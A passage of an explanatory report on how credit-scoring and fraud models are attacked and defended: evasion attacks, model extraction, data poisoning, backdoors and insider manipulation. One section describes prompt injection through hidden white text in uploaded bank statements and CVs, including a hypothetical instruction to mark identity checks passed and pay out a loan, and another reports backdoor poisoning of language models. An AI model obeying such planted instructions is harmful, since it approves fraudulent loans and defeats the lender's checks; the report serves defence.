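In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on records of 396,030 loans from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with investors. To predict which borrowers would repay, they trained a logistic regression (the same type of formula as the toy scorecard), a neural network, and a transformer adapted to tables.

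The attacks could alter only annual income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on cards and other revolving credit, the share of that credit in use, the purpose of the loan and the postcode. There were four of them:

- The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) moves each field by a fixed amount in the direction that makes the borrower look safer.
- Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps within the same limits.
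- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the line between refusal and approval.
- Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen fields to extreme values without using the gradient, and resembles corrupted data more than a clever lie.

Niewzwaag and colleagues measured the results mainly by ROC AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of defaulters a model catches against the share of repaying borrowers it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off.

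All three models' ROC AUC fell only slightly under attack, from between 0.90 and 0.91 on unaltered data to between 0.855 and 0.878. A lender that watched only this measure would miss most of the damage, because ROC AUC covers all cut-offs, whereas a lender uses one, and DeepFool moves people just past it. The transformer caught 76% of defaulters in the unaltered data but only 51% after DeepFool, or 60% when averaged over all the paper's cross-validation runs.

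The attacks were in some ways easier than they would be in practice. Lenders can get card balances from a credit bureau, so an applicant could not just invent them. The allowed change of 0.1 was also large, at a tenth of each field's range. For example, if incomes ran from zero to $250,000 after extreme values were removed, an applicant could add $25,000, while the median borrower earned $64,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks do not fully reflect what borrowers can feasibly do or what lenders verify.

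The high starting score of 0.90 is also suspicious. When the team repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, a similar company, the models scored only 0.70 to 0.71 before any attack. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) got about 0.72 from Lending Club data in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*. A field in the larger dataset may have raised the score by giving away the outcome more directly than a real application would. The postcode is worth checking, because the Prosper experiment used the borrower's state instead.

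### Why did the defended models do better under attack?

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked examples, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. Niewzwaag and colleagues used one attacked example for every four clean ones. The table shows the transformer's ROC AUC in their five-fold evaluation.

| Attack used in training | Clean data | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
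|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixture of all | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training against FGSM did not improve resistance to salt-and-pepper noise, or vice versa. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that a lender who does not know which attack to expect should train on a mixture.

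The strangest result is that a model trained against FGSM predicted defaults much better when defaulters had falsified their applications (0.980) than when they had told the truth. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the altered fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise.

Their tables suggest that this shift revealed which borrowers would default. Under the gradient attacks, each model approved the same share of good borrowers as before, to three decimal places, which implies that the attacks altered only the records of people who went on to default. If so, every altered record belonged to a defaulter, and a model that learned to spot alterations would seem excellent at predicting defaults. A real lender has no such clue, because applicants who lie do not know whether they will default, and many people who exaggerate their income repay their loans.

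The attack also does not seem to have adapted to the defence. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, so an FGSM attack calculated on a particular logistic regression can only lower the risk that model assigns to an altered application, and can't help it catch a defaulter it would otherwise have missed. Yet the logistic regression trained against FGSM caught 71% of defaulters in clean data and 87% in attacked data. The alterations must have been calculated on some other model, probably the undefended one. An attacker who studied the defended model would have altered the applications differently.

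The results for salt-and-pepper noise support this reading. The noise affected good borrowers too, so it did not distinguish them from defaulters, and training against it raised the ROC AUC by at most 0.018. A fairer test of the gradient attacks would alter the applications of both good and bad borrowers and recalculate the attack for each defended model. Until someone does that, the scores near 0.98 are not evidence that adversarial training makes a lender safer.

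### Attacks that keep the application consistent

Simonetto and colleagues ran their constrained attack on five types of neural network trained on Lending Club data. They attacked only applications that the lender should refuse, gave the attacker full access to the model, and counted any altered application that broke a rule as a failed attack. The table shows the percentage of these applications that each model classified correctly.

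| Model type | Ordinary training, before attack | Ordinary training, after attack | Adversarial training, before attack | Adversarial training, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These are the best figures in favour of adversarial training. With it, TabTransformer and RLN kept most of their accuracy under attack, and neither did better under attack than before it, as expected in a sound test. But the same training barely helped VIME, and it made STG and TabNet far less accurate even on unaltered applications. Without adversarial training, all five models were about equally accurate before the attack, but only STG stayed accurate under it. A lender that compared them on ordinary data would have had no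 reason to prefer STG.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. In the 2023 version of this research, an older gradient attack reduced the accuracy of RLN on credit data to 1.9%. In the 2024 version, the same attack left accuracy at 68.3%, but three other attacks reduced it to less than 1%.

This line of work began with a 2020 study of credit scoring by Ghamizi and colleagues, carried out with a major bank. According to Simonetto and colleagues, the study showed that borrowers control only some of a model's inputs, because the bank's software processes their answers and adds its own fields. An attacker who does not know about those fields may submit a combination that looks impossible. The study also found that changes had to be subtle, because staff checking applications by hand could catch odd ones.

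Models other than neural networks are also at risk. *Security and Robustness of Automated Credit Decision Algorithms* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, tested logistic regression and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, against small changes to income, debt ratio and credit utilisation. XGBoost was more accurate but significantly easier to fool, and retraining on attacked examples reduced the weakness without removing it. XGBoost is probably easier to fool because decision trees split borrowers at sharp thresholds, so a tiny change can send someone down a different branch.

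### Learning the model by applying repeatedly

Most applicants can't download a bank's model, but they may be able to learn how it works by trying different answers. Suppose a form reports only approval or refusal, and it refuses our applicant at a ratio of 0.45 but approves her at 0.35. She tries 0.40, then the middle of whichever half contains the cut-off, and so on. After seven tries she knows the cut-off to within 0.001, and she can understate her ratio by just enough to be approved.

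A form that displays the probability reveals much more. The applicant sees 10.9% at a ratio of 0.45 and 7.6% at 0.35. Converted to log-odds, these are −2.1 and −2.5, so raising the ratio by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the log-odds, and the ratio's weight must be 4. She cannot change her bureau score, but a friend with a different score can supply a third result, and the three results reveal the whole formula. Reconstructing a model from its answers is called model extraction. Bank A's web screen, which recalculates its figures whenever an applicant adds information, would make this fairly easy.

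Real models have too many inputs to solve by hand, but an attacker can collect many applications with their results and train a substitute model that gives similar answers. He then attacks the substitute and submits only the finished application to the bank. Zeng and colleagues call this a transfer-based attack, and it works when the two models have similar boundaries between good and bad borrowers. Simonetto and colleagues note that an attacker might train the substitute on a public dataset from another lender, without querying the target at all.

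Attacking the bank directly takes far more queries. The genetic search in the 2023 study tested 100 new variants in each of 100 generations, which meant 10,000 calls to the model for one application. It also needed the model's probabilities, because a refusal alone does not show whether a variant came closer to approval. No lender should let a customer apply 10,000 times, but an automated quotation service with no limit on requests might answer that many in an afternoon.

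### Instructions hidden in uploaded documents

Some lenders now use language models to read payslips, bank statements and letters. The model receives the lender's instructions and the applicant's document as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by hiding instructions for the model in a document or message. FinBox Research's *The risk hiding inside every uploaded document*, a newsletter from a lending technology company, gives a hypothetical example. A borrower uploads a genuine bank statement with an added instruction, in white text on a white background, to mark the identity check as passed and pay out the loan. A loan officer would not see the instruction, and checking that the account exists would not reveal it.

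There seems to be no public count of such attempts in lending, and the best evidence of their frequency comes from recruitment. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text. The half-yearly share was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

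Zhang and colleagues call 1% a conservative lower bound, but a manual check suggested that about 14% of the flags were false alarms, which would lower the figure to about 0.9%. They also examined 100 of the CVs that their detectors had cleared and found no hidden text, but 100 is too few to rule out many misses.

More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instructions. Applicants had hidden extra skills or job experience in them, a trick that predates language models and also works on simple keyword searches. By the definition used here, this is a false or padded application rather than prompt injection. Roughly 140 CVs, or 0.07% of the total, contained instructions. A lender should probably worry more about hidden false data than about hidden instructions, although a successful instruction could do more harm in a system that can pay out money by itself.

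In laboratory tests for *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) inserted hidden text into job candidates' profiles and counted a success when a model raised the candidate's rating. The attack succeeded on GPT-5 Mini about 95% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, but 17% to 26% of the time at a high one, depending on where the text was. For several models, the most effective text claimed that the employer had relaxed the job requirements, rather than praising the candidate. The equivalent for a loan application would be a payslip with a note that the bank has relaxed its lending criteria.

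Those models are now more than a year old, but the problem persists. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), published in November, reports that 65.1% of 3,000 attacks made through industrial documents succeeded, on tasks such as customs classification and procurement. Attacks meant to falsify the result worked best, succeeding 74% to 97% of the time depending on the task. The type of attack seemed to matter more than the type of task, which suggests that loan documents would not be much safer. *FinVault* (2026), a set of test attacks on financial AI agents, has a separate category for credit and lending. It includes customers who pose as someone in authority or make emotional appeals, neither of which needs hidden text.

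### Which defences work against applicants?

**Verified income.** The best defence against a false income is to get the figure from the applicant's employer, bank or tax authority. The lender in the example would then calculate a ratio of 0.45 and refuse the loan, whatever income the applicant claimed. Verifying a field also means an evasion attack can't alter it. Verification does not help against real but temporary changes, such as a briefly lowered card balance, but the lender can use the average balance over several months instead of the balance on the day. Income is also harder to verify for people who are self-employed or paid in cash, so a lender that insists on verification will turn some of them away.

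Checks for contradictions between answers are cheaper and catch careless liars, but they are much less effective against a constrained attack, which searches specifically for answers that agree with each other.

**Limits on repeat applications.** A lender can restrict how many quotations one person gets, tie the limit to a verified identity instead of an email address, and show a decision with its main reasons rather than an exact probability. It can also keep earlier answers and ask for proof when a stated income rises between attempts. These measures would have stopped our applicant's search after two or three tries. They are less effective against a group of people who pool their results, or against a substitute model trained on another lender's data, and they do nothing about loan officers who rescore a customer until the loan is approved. They also prevent honest customers from seeing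 how a smaller loan or a paid-off debt would change their offer.

The evidence supports adversarial training as an addition to verification but not as a replacement. It worked well for two of the five networks that Simonetto and colleagues tested and made two others useless. A lender that tries it should measure the share of bad loans the retrained model catches at the lender's actual cut-off, both on clean data and under attacks recalculated for that model.

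**Filters for hidden text.** General-purpose detectors look for suspicious wording, and they did badly on real CVs. Two that Zhang and colleagues tried found 5% and 7% of the CVs with hidden text. A third found 87%, but fewer than 1% of the CVs it flagged had hidden text. Zhang and colleagues did better by comparing what a person sees on the page with what software extracts from the file. Their cheaper method looks for tiny or background-coloured text and costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV. *PhantomLint* (2025) takes a similar approach to documents in general and reports very few false alarms, but neither method can detect false claims in visible text.

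**Instructions to the model.** A lender can also tell the model to ignore any commands in the document. When Mu and colleagues added a rule against cheating to the prompt, attack success fell by 10.1% and wrongful rejections rose by 12.5%. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that no attack succeeded when the applicant's text was placed between markers and everything inside them was declared to be data, whereas filters alone let through 16.7% of attacks. But the screener in this test was a simulation that responded only to commands outside the markers, so attacks inside them could not succeed. A real language model also reads the text between the markers and may obey it.

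**Fixed decision rules.** A lender is safer if it assumes the language model will sometimes be fooled and limits what the model can do. FinBox Research recommends that the model extract only specific fields, such as dates, names and balances, and that ordinary program code decide when a case needs human review. If that code also controls the cut-off and the release of money, a sentence in a bank statement cannot change either. The sentence can still lead the model to report an income of 5,000 as 8,000, and the code will then apply its rule correctly to a false number and approve the loan. The lender therefore has to check the extracted figures against the bank's or employer's own records, just as it would if the applicant had typed them in.

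## Can the model be corrupted through its training data or its supplier?

Every loan a bank grants today becomes a training example for a later version of its model, once the borrower has repaid or defaulted. Lenders retrain because jobs, prices and borrowers change, and a model fitted to old loans gradually gets worse. But retraining also lets outsiders influence the model without editing its weights, because the way they repay their loans changes what the next version learns about people like them. Doing this to mislead the model is one form of data poisoning.

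A lender that buys its model has a further problem, because the supplier chooses the training data, the code and the weights.

### A ring that repays its loans

Suppose a lender has made 200 loans to one segment of borrowers, and 30 of them defaulted. The default rate is 15%, above the lender's cut-off of 10%, so the lender refuses new applicants from that segment. A ring of fraudsters then takes out 150 small loans in the segment and repays them all. When the lender next retrains the model, the data contain 30 defaults in 350 loans, or 8.6%, and the lender begins to approve these applicants. With 100 repaid loans, the rate would have been exactly 10%.

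Few models keep an explicit list of segments, but decision trees come close. A tree sorts past borrowers into small groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions. Its prediction for a new applicant is the default rate in that applicant's leaf.

The ring first has to get 150 loans from a lender that refuses the segment. It might use starter loans of $500, for which the lender accepts more risk. If each loan costs 10% in interest, the ring pays $7,500, and false identities at $100 each add $15,000. The $75,000 it borrows is the lender's money, so it needs little capital of its own. If the retrained model then approves loans of $10,000, defaulting on three of them more than covers the total cost of $22,500.

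The opportunity would end once six new defaults pushed the segment back above the cut-off (36 of 356 loans, or 10.1%) and the lender retrained the model again. But lenders often record a default only after months of missed payments. A ring that took 50 large loans at once could leave with $500,000. Meanwhile, the lender would also approve ordinary applicants from the segment, 15% of whom still default.

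However, the ring could more easily use its 150 borrowers' perfect repayment records to apply for larger loans, which requires no change to the model. Poisoning is worthwhile mainly for a ring with many more identities that have no repayment history. It also works badly if the model uses loan size, because the model can then learn that only the small loans in this segment are safe. There seems to be no public case of a ring poisoning a lender's model in this way.

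### Labels, features and whole records

Zeng and colleagues divide data poisoning in finance into three types, which in lending require different kinds of access:

- Label poisoning changes a recorded outcome, such as a default that becomes "repaid". An outsider would have to break into the loan records to do this.
- Feature poisoning changes the recorded inputs. Applicants can do a little of it by lying, because a false income stays in the record after the decision.
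- Instance-level poisoning adds whole records. The ring does this by borrowing, and a check for false outcomes finds nothing, because the loans existed and the borrowers repaid them.

A single false training record can change the decision about one applicant. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested this kind of attack on 1,480 cases from 30 public datasets. For each case, the test added one exact copy with the wrong outcome to a training set of at most 2,400 records. The lending equivalent is a fraudster planting a record of an old loan, marked as repaid, with the same details as their planned application. Among cases the model had judged correctly, the copy reversed 98.7% of predictions by a random forest, 52% by CatBoost (a boosted-tree method), and 1.8% by a logistic regression.

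Random forests are vulnerable because most of their trees train on the copy and can give it a leaf of its own. Each tree typically trains on a random sample that includes about 63% of the records, and at the usual default settings it can keep splitting until a leaf holds a single record. Requiring at least 100 loans in every leaf would probably make the model much harder to fool. Logistic regression fits all the records with one formula, so a single record has little effect, but it was the least accurate of the models before the attack.

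Alparslan mainly studied tabular foundation models, which take a table of past cases as input for each decision instead of being trained on the lender's data. One false row in that table reversed 53% of correct predictions in one such model and 65% in another, and three rows reversed almost all. Accuracy on other cases barely changed, so a routine performance check would miss the attack. The attacker can also delete the row after the decision, which leaves no trace unless the lender keeps a copy of the table the model used.

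### Poisoning a bank's fraud detector

The most detailed experiment on poisoning through ordinary use concerns fraud rather than credit. At the Politecnico di Milano, Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated two months of attacks on six fraud detectors, using an Italian bank's transfers with mostly synthetic frauds added. The detectors retrained every week or two. The simulated attacker controlled 30 customers' accounts and worked in a loop:

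1. Study the victim's past transfers and draft a theft that resembles them in amount and timing.
2. Test the draft on a home-made copy of the detector, and lower the amount until the copy accepts it.
3. Submit the transfer. If the bank's detector accepts it, the transfer enters the training data as legitimate.
4. Wait for the bank to retrain, then try larger amounts.

The accepted thefts made up only about one to four of every 10,000 transactions. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector still stole between €42,000 and €350,000, depending on the detector and how greedy the attacker was. An attacker who knew the inputs and the retraining schedule did not consistently do better, but one who knew everything was never caught and stole up to €1.03 million.

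To defend against this, the team altered real transfers to look like a careful thief's, changing details such as the recipient's account and the IP address but keeping the amount and time. They labelled the altered transfers that fooled the detector as fraud and added them to the training data. The table shows the average amount stolen across three levels of greed, in thousands of euros, when the detector was retrained every two weeks.

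| Detector | No knowledge, undefended | No knowledge, defended | Full knowledge, undefended | Full knowledge, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Active learning (random forest plus a neural network) | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |

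The countermeasure nearly stopped the uninformed attacker against XGBoost and the random forest, but did little to protect the active-learning system. It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, when about four in five of the detectors' alarms were already false. Anomaly detection, which looks for unusual records, did not help consistently because the thefts closely resembled normal transfers.

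Poisoning does not explain all of these losses. Paladini and colleagues did not test a detector that never retrained, so it is unclear how much the attacker would have stolen by evasion alone. Accepted thefts also became part of the victim's spending history, which made the next theft look more normal even before retraining. The simulation protected a victim only when the detector raised an alarm, whereas real customers sometimes notice missing money themselves.

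In the simulated bank, an undetected theft stayed in the data as a legitimate transfer. An unpaid loan, however, eventually enters a lender's data as a default, so a ring has to repay its loans for as long as it wants to influence the model.

### Backdoors planted through data

The ring's 150 loans make the model more lenient towards everyone in the segment. A backdoor, by contrast, is hidden behaviour that is switched on only by a secret input pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally for all other applicants.

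Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, planted backdoors in models trained on tabular data. They shifted the fields of 1% of the training records by a calculated pattern, the trigger, keeping every value within its normal range, and labelled those records with the outcome they wanted. To imitate an attacker who does not know the victim's model, they calculated the trigger on a neural network and used the poisoned data to train XGBoost. Across all five datasets, the trigger worked on XGBoost about 94% to 100% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary cases hardly changed. Two published defences, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, missed every attack on the neural networks, and two others usually failed.

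The data included card fraud, bank marketing and personal income, but no loan defaults. The attacker could also edit the whole training set. In lending, the trigger pattern might involve credit bureau fields that an applicant cannot set when trying to use it.

How well a backdoor works also depends heavily on the data. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024), a study from the German insurer Debeka and the University of Koblenz, tested attacks on neural networks and boosted trees using two insurance datasets. A few added records could be enough to plant a backdoor, but the attacks worked well on one dataset and poorly on the other.

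An attacker can corrupt a language model with very few poisoned examples relative to its size. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that larger models did not need more. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish when triggered. This matters to lenders that use language models to read payslips, but it is weak evidence about credit models, because they learn from a table of loans that nobody can add to by publishing a web page. The figure of 250 also doesn't indicate how many loans a ring would need to poison a credit model. The ring in the example above needed 100 because the segment was small.

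When a backdoor enters only through the outcomes in poisoned data, the attacker relies on ordinary training to teach the model which inputs contain the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can therefore learn to recognise the trigger by running the same training on the same number of examples, correctly marked as triggered or not. If the trigger is too well disguised for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker's model cannot learn it either.

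Getting the examples is difficult for a lender, since it may not recognise a triggered application until several fraudulent loans have gone bad. The proof also does not cover an attacker who sets the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training, and a supplier can do both.

### The undetectable backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) opens with a hypothetical bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train its loan model. The model performs well on the bank's test data. But Snoogle has kept a secret key, and sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank approves their loans.

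The backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model h̃ and produces a secret key. The other takes any application x and the key, and returns a similar application x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure without the key can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained model noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the black-box version of the definition, the procedure without the key can only submit applications and see the decisions. In the white-box version, it also sees the weights and the training data.

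The black-box backdoor works with any model and relies on digital signatures, the technique that lenders use to protect model files. Snoogle adds a small program that treats one part of the application as a message and another as its signature, and reverses the model's decision if the signature is valid. Creating a valid signature requires Snoogle's key, although anyone can check one. To find even one application on which the backdoored model differs from the original, a bank would have to forge a signature, so testing ten million applications is no more useful than testing ten thousand. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe they do, but nobody has proved it.

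The white-box result is more surprising but covers fewer models. One of its two constructions uses random Fourier features, a method that makes decisions with this formula:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Honest training draws the directions gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and fits the weights wᵢ to the data. Snoogle follows the same steps, but draws the gᵢ from a distribution that only looks normal, chosen so that adding the secret key to x turns every angle by about half a circle. Each cosine then changes sign, and so does the decision. To recognise the false distribution, the bank would have to solve a problem at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, on which much modern encryption depends. The other construction, for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, relies on the assumed difficulty of finding a "planted clique", a fully connected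 group hidden in a random network.

Watching Snoogle train the model would help only if the bank also controlled the random numbers used in training. Further training on the bank's own loans may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent, the usual way to adjust weights, leaves it unchanged.

The theorem is less of a threat to a simple scorecard. A secure signature needs a few hundred bits, and the cents in a loan amount can hold fewer than seven. An application with a dozen fields therefore has too little room for a signature, although one with hundreds of fields or an uploaded document may have enough. A shorter secret code would fit into fewer fields and would probably still escape a test on past applications, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply. The black-box construction also does not hide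 the signature checker from someone who can read the program. A bank that runs a twelve-weight formula in its own software can see that the program contains nothing else, but a bank that sends applications to the supplier's server cannot check what runs there.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way of defending against backdoors without first checking for them. The method queries a suspect model on other, random-looking applications, never on the one being decided, and works out the answer from the results.

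The toy scorecard shows how this works when the right answer is a weighted sum. The applicant with a ratio of 0.45 and a bureau score of 640 had log-odds of default of −2.1. Suppose she has paid for a trigger and the model now reports −4. The bank instead asks about three invented applicants:

- ratio 0.30, score 640: log-odds −2.7
- ratio 0.40, score 700: log-odds −2.9
- ratio 0.25, score 700: log-odds −3.5

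Adding the first two applicants' inputs and subtracting the third's gives 0.45 and 640. Combining their log-odds the same way gives −2.7 − 2.9 + 3.5 = −2.1, so the bank refuses her. The trigger has no effect because the model never receives her application. The supplier could corrupt the answers for the invented applicants only by making the model wrong about many ordinary people, which would show up in tests. The bank repeats the process with other invented applicants in case the model's answer for one of them is corrupted.

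The 2024 paper proves that versions of this method work when the true outcomes are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The condition applies to the outcomes in the population, so a dishonest supplier cannot break it. But loan outcomes probably don't satisfy it, because borrowers with identical applications often have different outcomes. If a simple formula did describe repayment well, a bank with enough past loans could fit one itself and would not need the supplier's model.

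Randomised smoothing, an older method, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the application. It can neutralise a trigger that is smaller than the alterations, and the 2022 paper proposed it only for triggers that small. But a supplier who expects smoothing can make the model wrong for all applications similar to a chosen one, so that the average is wrong too.

### Which defences work against poisoning and dishonest suppliers?

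**Data provenance.** A lender should record where each training record came from and who has changed it. It can then compare the training table with the original loan ledger to find defaults relabelled as repaid. Alparslan also recommends checking for copies of the application before each decision, which would catch the one-row attack. Provenance records do not identify the ring in advance, since its loans are real. But if investigators later link the loans through a shared device or bank account, the lender can remove them and retrain, or return to an earlier model. Public datasets are a poor substitute for such records. Kühlem and colleagues took both of their datasets from Kaggle and could not establish where either originally came from.

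**Caps on influence.** Suppose the ring applied through one broker, and the lender counts at most 20 loans from any broker in a segment. The default rate is then 30 in 220, or 13.6%, and the segment stays above the cut-off. The ring could get round this cap by using eight brokers. Weighting loans by amount is harder to evade. If the 200 older loans were for $10,000 each, the ring's $75,000 lowers the default rate only to 14.5%. To lower it further, the ring would have to borrow and repay far larger sums. But a few large loans can then dominate what the model learns.

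**Comparison with a model trained on older data.** A sudden fall from 15% to 8.6% in one segment, with little change elsewhere, is a good reason to examine the new loans before releasing the model. The older data should go back at least a year, because a patient ring can spread its loans over several retrainings. A genuine improvement in the segment would look the same at first, so someone has to investigate the borrowers.

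**Reproducible training.** If the lender keeps the data, code and random numbers used in training, it can retrain the model and check that the result matches the one in service. This exposes changes made after training, including any that staff make to a live model. It doesn't detect poisoned data, because retraining on the same data produces the same poisoned model.

**Signed files.** Signatures protect a model only from changes after signing, and a dishonest supplier will happily sign one with a backdoor.

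The theorem shows that a bank cannot catch such a supplier by testing the model on held-out data or, for the models in the white-box result, by inspecting the weights. Rerunning the training to check it also fails if the supplier picks the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. That works if the bank is only renting computing power and can specify the training method and data, but most banks that buy a model are also paying for the supplier's expertise.

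The theorem does not rule out comparing the purchased model with an independent one on live applications. A bank could fit its own simple scorecard and send a case to a loan officer whenever the two strongly disagree. A disagreement would not prove that a backdoor exists, because models without backdoors also disagree, but Snoogle could then reliably sell approvals only to people whose scores on the bank's scorecard are already close to acceptable. The bank would have to do more manual reviews, many of them for good borrowers whom the more accurate purchased model had classified correctly.

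## What can an insider change, and what stops it?

An employee can change a lending decision using access the lender has already given them, without planting a backdoor or stealing a password. Contractors can do the same, and some of this tampering takes no technical skill.

### From the application form to the scoring code

In the toy scorecard, the applicant with a ratio of 0.45 and a bureau score of 640 missed the 10% cut-off, at 10.9%. An insider could get her the loan in at least six ways, which the table lists from least to most technical.

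| What the insider changes | Example | Whose decisions change |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's data | A loan officer enters a ratio of 0.42, and the probability falls to 9.8% | Hers |
| Manual override | A loan officer approves her despite the 10.9% | Hers |
| Stored record | A clerk changes her saved bureau score to 655, and the probability falls to 9.5% | Hers, now and whenever the lender uses the record again |
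| Cut-off | A manager raises it from 10% to 12% | Everyone between 10% and 12% |
| Model parameter | A developer changes the constant from −4.0 to −4.3, and her probability falls to 8.3% | Everyone whose original probability was between 10% and 13% |
| Scoring code | A programmer adds a rule that approves any request for exactly $7,313 | Anyone who knows the number |

Many employees can make the first two changes, but each affects only one loan. Few can change the constant, which affects every applicant's score. Raising the cut-off is easier to detect than changing the constant, because anyone who compares the live cut-off with the lender's written policy will notice the difference.

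In a manual override, a member of staff departs from the model's result. Lenders allow this because an officer may have a good reason, such as knowing that an applicant's debts date from an illness or that the applicant is about to start a better-paid job. But an officer can also use an override to help a friend, and a single loan of this kind looks much like an honest exception.

Abuse is easier to see across many loans. Suppose an officer has overridden 40 refusals of applicants with an average probability of default of 12%. About five should default if the officer's judgement adds nothing, and fewer if it helps. The chance of twelve or more defaults would be well under 1%, so a count that high would justify an investigation, although it might take a year or more to emerge. Overrides that turn an approval into a refusal are harder to check, because the applicant never gets a loan to repay.

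Patrick Hall, a machine-learning specialist, described more technical possibilities in *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* (O'Reilly, 2019). An insider could relabel past loans in the training data so that the next model favours people like themselves. They could also add a rule to the live scoring code that responds to an unlikely combination of answers, such as an age of 0 and 99 years at the same address. If the lender combines the results of many models, the insider could hide the rule in just one of them. Hall adds that the aim may be to harm others, for example by making the model refuse a particular group. He offers the list as a brainstorm and reports no incidents, so it can help a lender decide what to check but is little evidence of what insiders actually do.

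### Loan officers who changed the answers

The strongest field evidence comes from a large European bank that did not let its loan officers override the model. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, found that the officers manipulated the model's inputs instead. An earlier version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), covers 242,011 consumer loan applications that 5,634 officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010.

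An officer typed in the applicant's details, and the system combined five scores into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using the same kind of formula as the toy scorecard. It automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off. The officer could then change an input and ask for a new rating. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. A separate risk-management system recorded every attempt, but officers were generally unaware of it and the bank rarely used it.

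Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked them against each other at least once a week.

On 1 January 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis, but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. This change made it possible to test why officers were re-entering data. If they were only correcting typing errors, the number of attempts for a given first rating should have stayed about the same. The table shows the average number of attempts per application, by first rating.

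| First rating | Cut-off at 14 (2008) | Cut-off at 11 (2009–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The number of attempts jumped at the first rating that the system rejected, which was 15 before the change and 12 afterwards. Applications rated 15 got fewer attempts under the new rule, presumably because they were too far from the cut-off to be worth the effort.

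About 16% of the applications that failed at first (some 5,600) had passed by the last attempt. The improvement came from the financial score, which depends on income, costs, assets and debts. There was no significant change in the scores for age and other personal details, past account activity or the outside credit bureau's data, all of which are harder for an officer to manipulate.

On 4 May 2009, one officer submitted a customer's application for a €4,000 loan five times in 13 minutes. The officer first entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The system rejected the application, and rejected it again when the officer raised the income to €1,950. It accepted the application when the officer lowered the debts to €10,000. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, and the system rejected the application. The officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

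Repayment records help separate manipulation from honest correction. A corrected application should be no riskier than others with the same rating. But among loans at the 2008 cut-off of 14, 12.2% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of those with one or two. At the later cut-off of 11, the figures were 10.1% and 7.8%. The gap was less than half a percentage point in both periods for loans rated two notches better than the cut-off, where officers had little reason to cheat. Defaults were also more common when officers made attempts quickly or reduced the customer's recorded costs and debts.

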